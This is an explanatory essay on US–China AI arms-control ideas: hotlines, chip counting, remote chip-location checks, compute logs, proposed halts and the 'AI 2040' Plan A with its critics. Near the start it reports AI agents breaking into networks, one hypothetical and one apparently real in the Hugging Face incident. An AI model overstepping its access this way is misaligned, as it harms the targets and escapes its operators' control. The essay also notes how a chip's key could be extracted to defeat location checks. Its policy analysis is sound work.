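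A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network by accident, US officials could tell China so before anyone mistook it for an attack. This helps only if the officials know about the accident. In July, after Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, OpenAI took four days to connect the break-in to its own agents.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles nine years later. That pace would be too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away. But the Cold War shows that rivals can progress from emergency communication to arms limits while remaining rivals, once each side thinks it can check the other's compliance.

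Companies have been asking for more international coordination than governments are offering. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin. OpenAI had earlier proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. An American president who opposes global rules could still accept a deal with China alone, and the two countries have most of the best models.

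### How inspectors could check a limit

Any serious agreement would need verification, meaning ways for one state to check that another is keeping its word. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes clear that developers' own reports aren't enough. The best place to start is the chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, so inspectors could in principle record each new chip as it leaves the factory.

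Counting chips helps because a training run needs a certain amount of arithmetic, and a chip can do only so much each second. Suppose the two countries ban training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and a good chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A country with hidden chips could reach the limit in the following times:

| Hidden chips | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years |
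| 10,000 | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 1 month |

An agreement could still work if inspectors lost track of 1,000 chips, but not if they lost track of 100,000. Smugglers may have moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia, which would be about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. Inspectors would therefore have to find chips already sold, which is much harder than counting new ones.

Better algorithms would make small numbers of chips more dangerous. If the computing needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years 1,000 hidden chips could do in three and a half months what would have taken them eight years at the start. The agreement would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research.

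Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. Their computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. The check reveals only the chip's rough location. But anyone who extracted the key could move the chip and use another device to reply from its old location.

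Knowing where chips are doesn't show what they are doing. An agreement might let a data centre run existing models for customers but not train new ones. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives compliance with such a rule as an example of what operators should be able to prove. One approach is to make operators keep a log that accounts for all the computing their chips do, then let inspectors rerun a random sample. If 1 percent of the entries disguised forbidden training, inspectors who checked 300 entries would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the disguised ones.

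Neither government would want the other's inspectors reading its code or military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect the site and report only whether the site complied. They call the idea speculative. It is also circular, because each side would have to trust an AI to check whether the other was building an untrustworthy one. The inspector could be a fairly weak, well-understood model, which would be easier to trust.

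Researchers have worked on verification since 2020, when people from companies and universities proposed borrowing tools from computer security and cryptography. Much of the necessary equipment is still missing. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States work with industry to create testing sites for the hardware and build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It also recommends government research programmes and prize competitions funded by philanthropists. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without permission. All this would cost very little compared with a national superintelligence project, and the intelligence tools would be useful even if China refused to sign an agreement.

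### Plans for a mutual halt or slowdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, has drafted an agreement to stop the most dangerous AI development. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the size of training runs and banned research likely to bring superintelligence closer. People could keep using current AI. The halt would last until developers could proceed without risking extinction, war or catastrophic misuse.

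The draft lists several drawbacks. The United States might give up its technological lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Its supporters think a race to superintelligence is worse. The ban on research looks like the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can write down an idea for a better algorithm without using thousands of chips. But without the ban, better algorithms would gradually make the limits on computing ineffective.

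Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a halt would last. Militaries want many of the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They were writing about voluntary halts and unverifiable treaties, so their criticism is weaker against a plan built around inspections, except in the years before the inspection equipment works.

In Plan A, the central scenario of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and put off superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan's six writers, who include Ryan Greenblatt, recommend it but don't predict that it will happen. They wrote it as a detailed story because they think most AI policies turn out to be unworkable when somebody tries to describe them in action.

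Each side's newest computers would be on territory the other could reach. A government that broke the deal could therefore expect to lose the computers it needed to benefit from cheating. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles MAIM, except that the two governments would agree to be vulnerable, while watching the same research. The plan also considers a secret Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail.

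Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in their systems. Publishing the research would make it much easier for outsiders to notice a dangerous training method or an attempt to give an AI secret loyalties. But it would also give any hidden project immediate access to every new algorithm. The plan would be safest if progress came mostly from things that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks.

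Somebody would still have to decide what the evidence meant. A few thousand missing chips could be a clerical error or the start of a secret project, and a developer's safety case could be sound or too optimistic. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports open research but argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it details how to make computing visible and give both countries leverage but includes no procedure for making decisions. If American and Chinese experts disagreed about whether the next model was safe, the agreement would need a rule for what to do next. Requiring both countries to approve would be the cautious choice, but either could then block progress for reasons unrelated to safety.

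Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the politics is harder than the engineering. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Some official Chinese writing now expresses a fear of losing control of AI, but the two countries could share that fear and still disagree about who should be ahead.

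This objection is serious for Plan A, but less so for a smaller bargain. If both countries worked at half speed, with inspectors checking their largest computing clusters, neither would gain on the other. The United States wouldn't have to share its algorithms, and either side could return to full speed if it caught the other cheating. China would be agreeing to stay behind by about seven months of progress, and would want something in return. The obvious request would be chips, which Amodei wants to keep from it.
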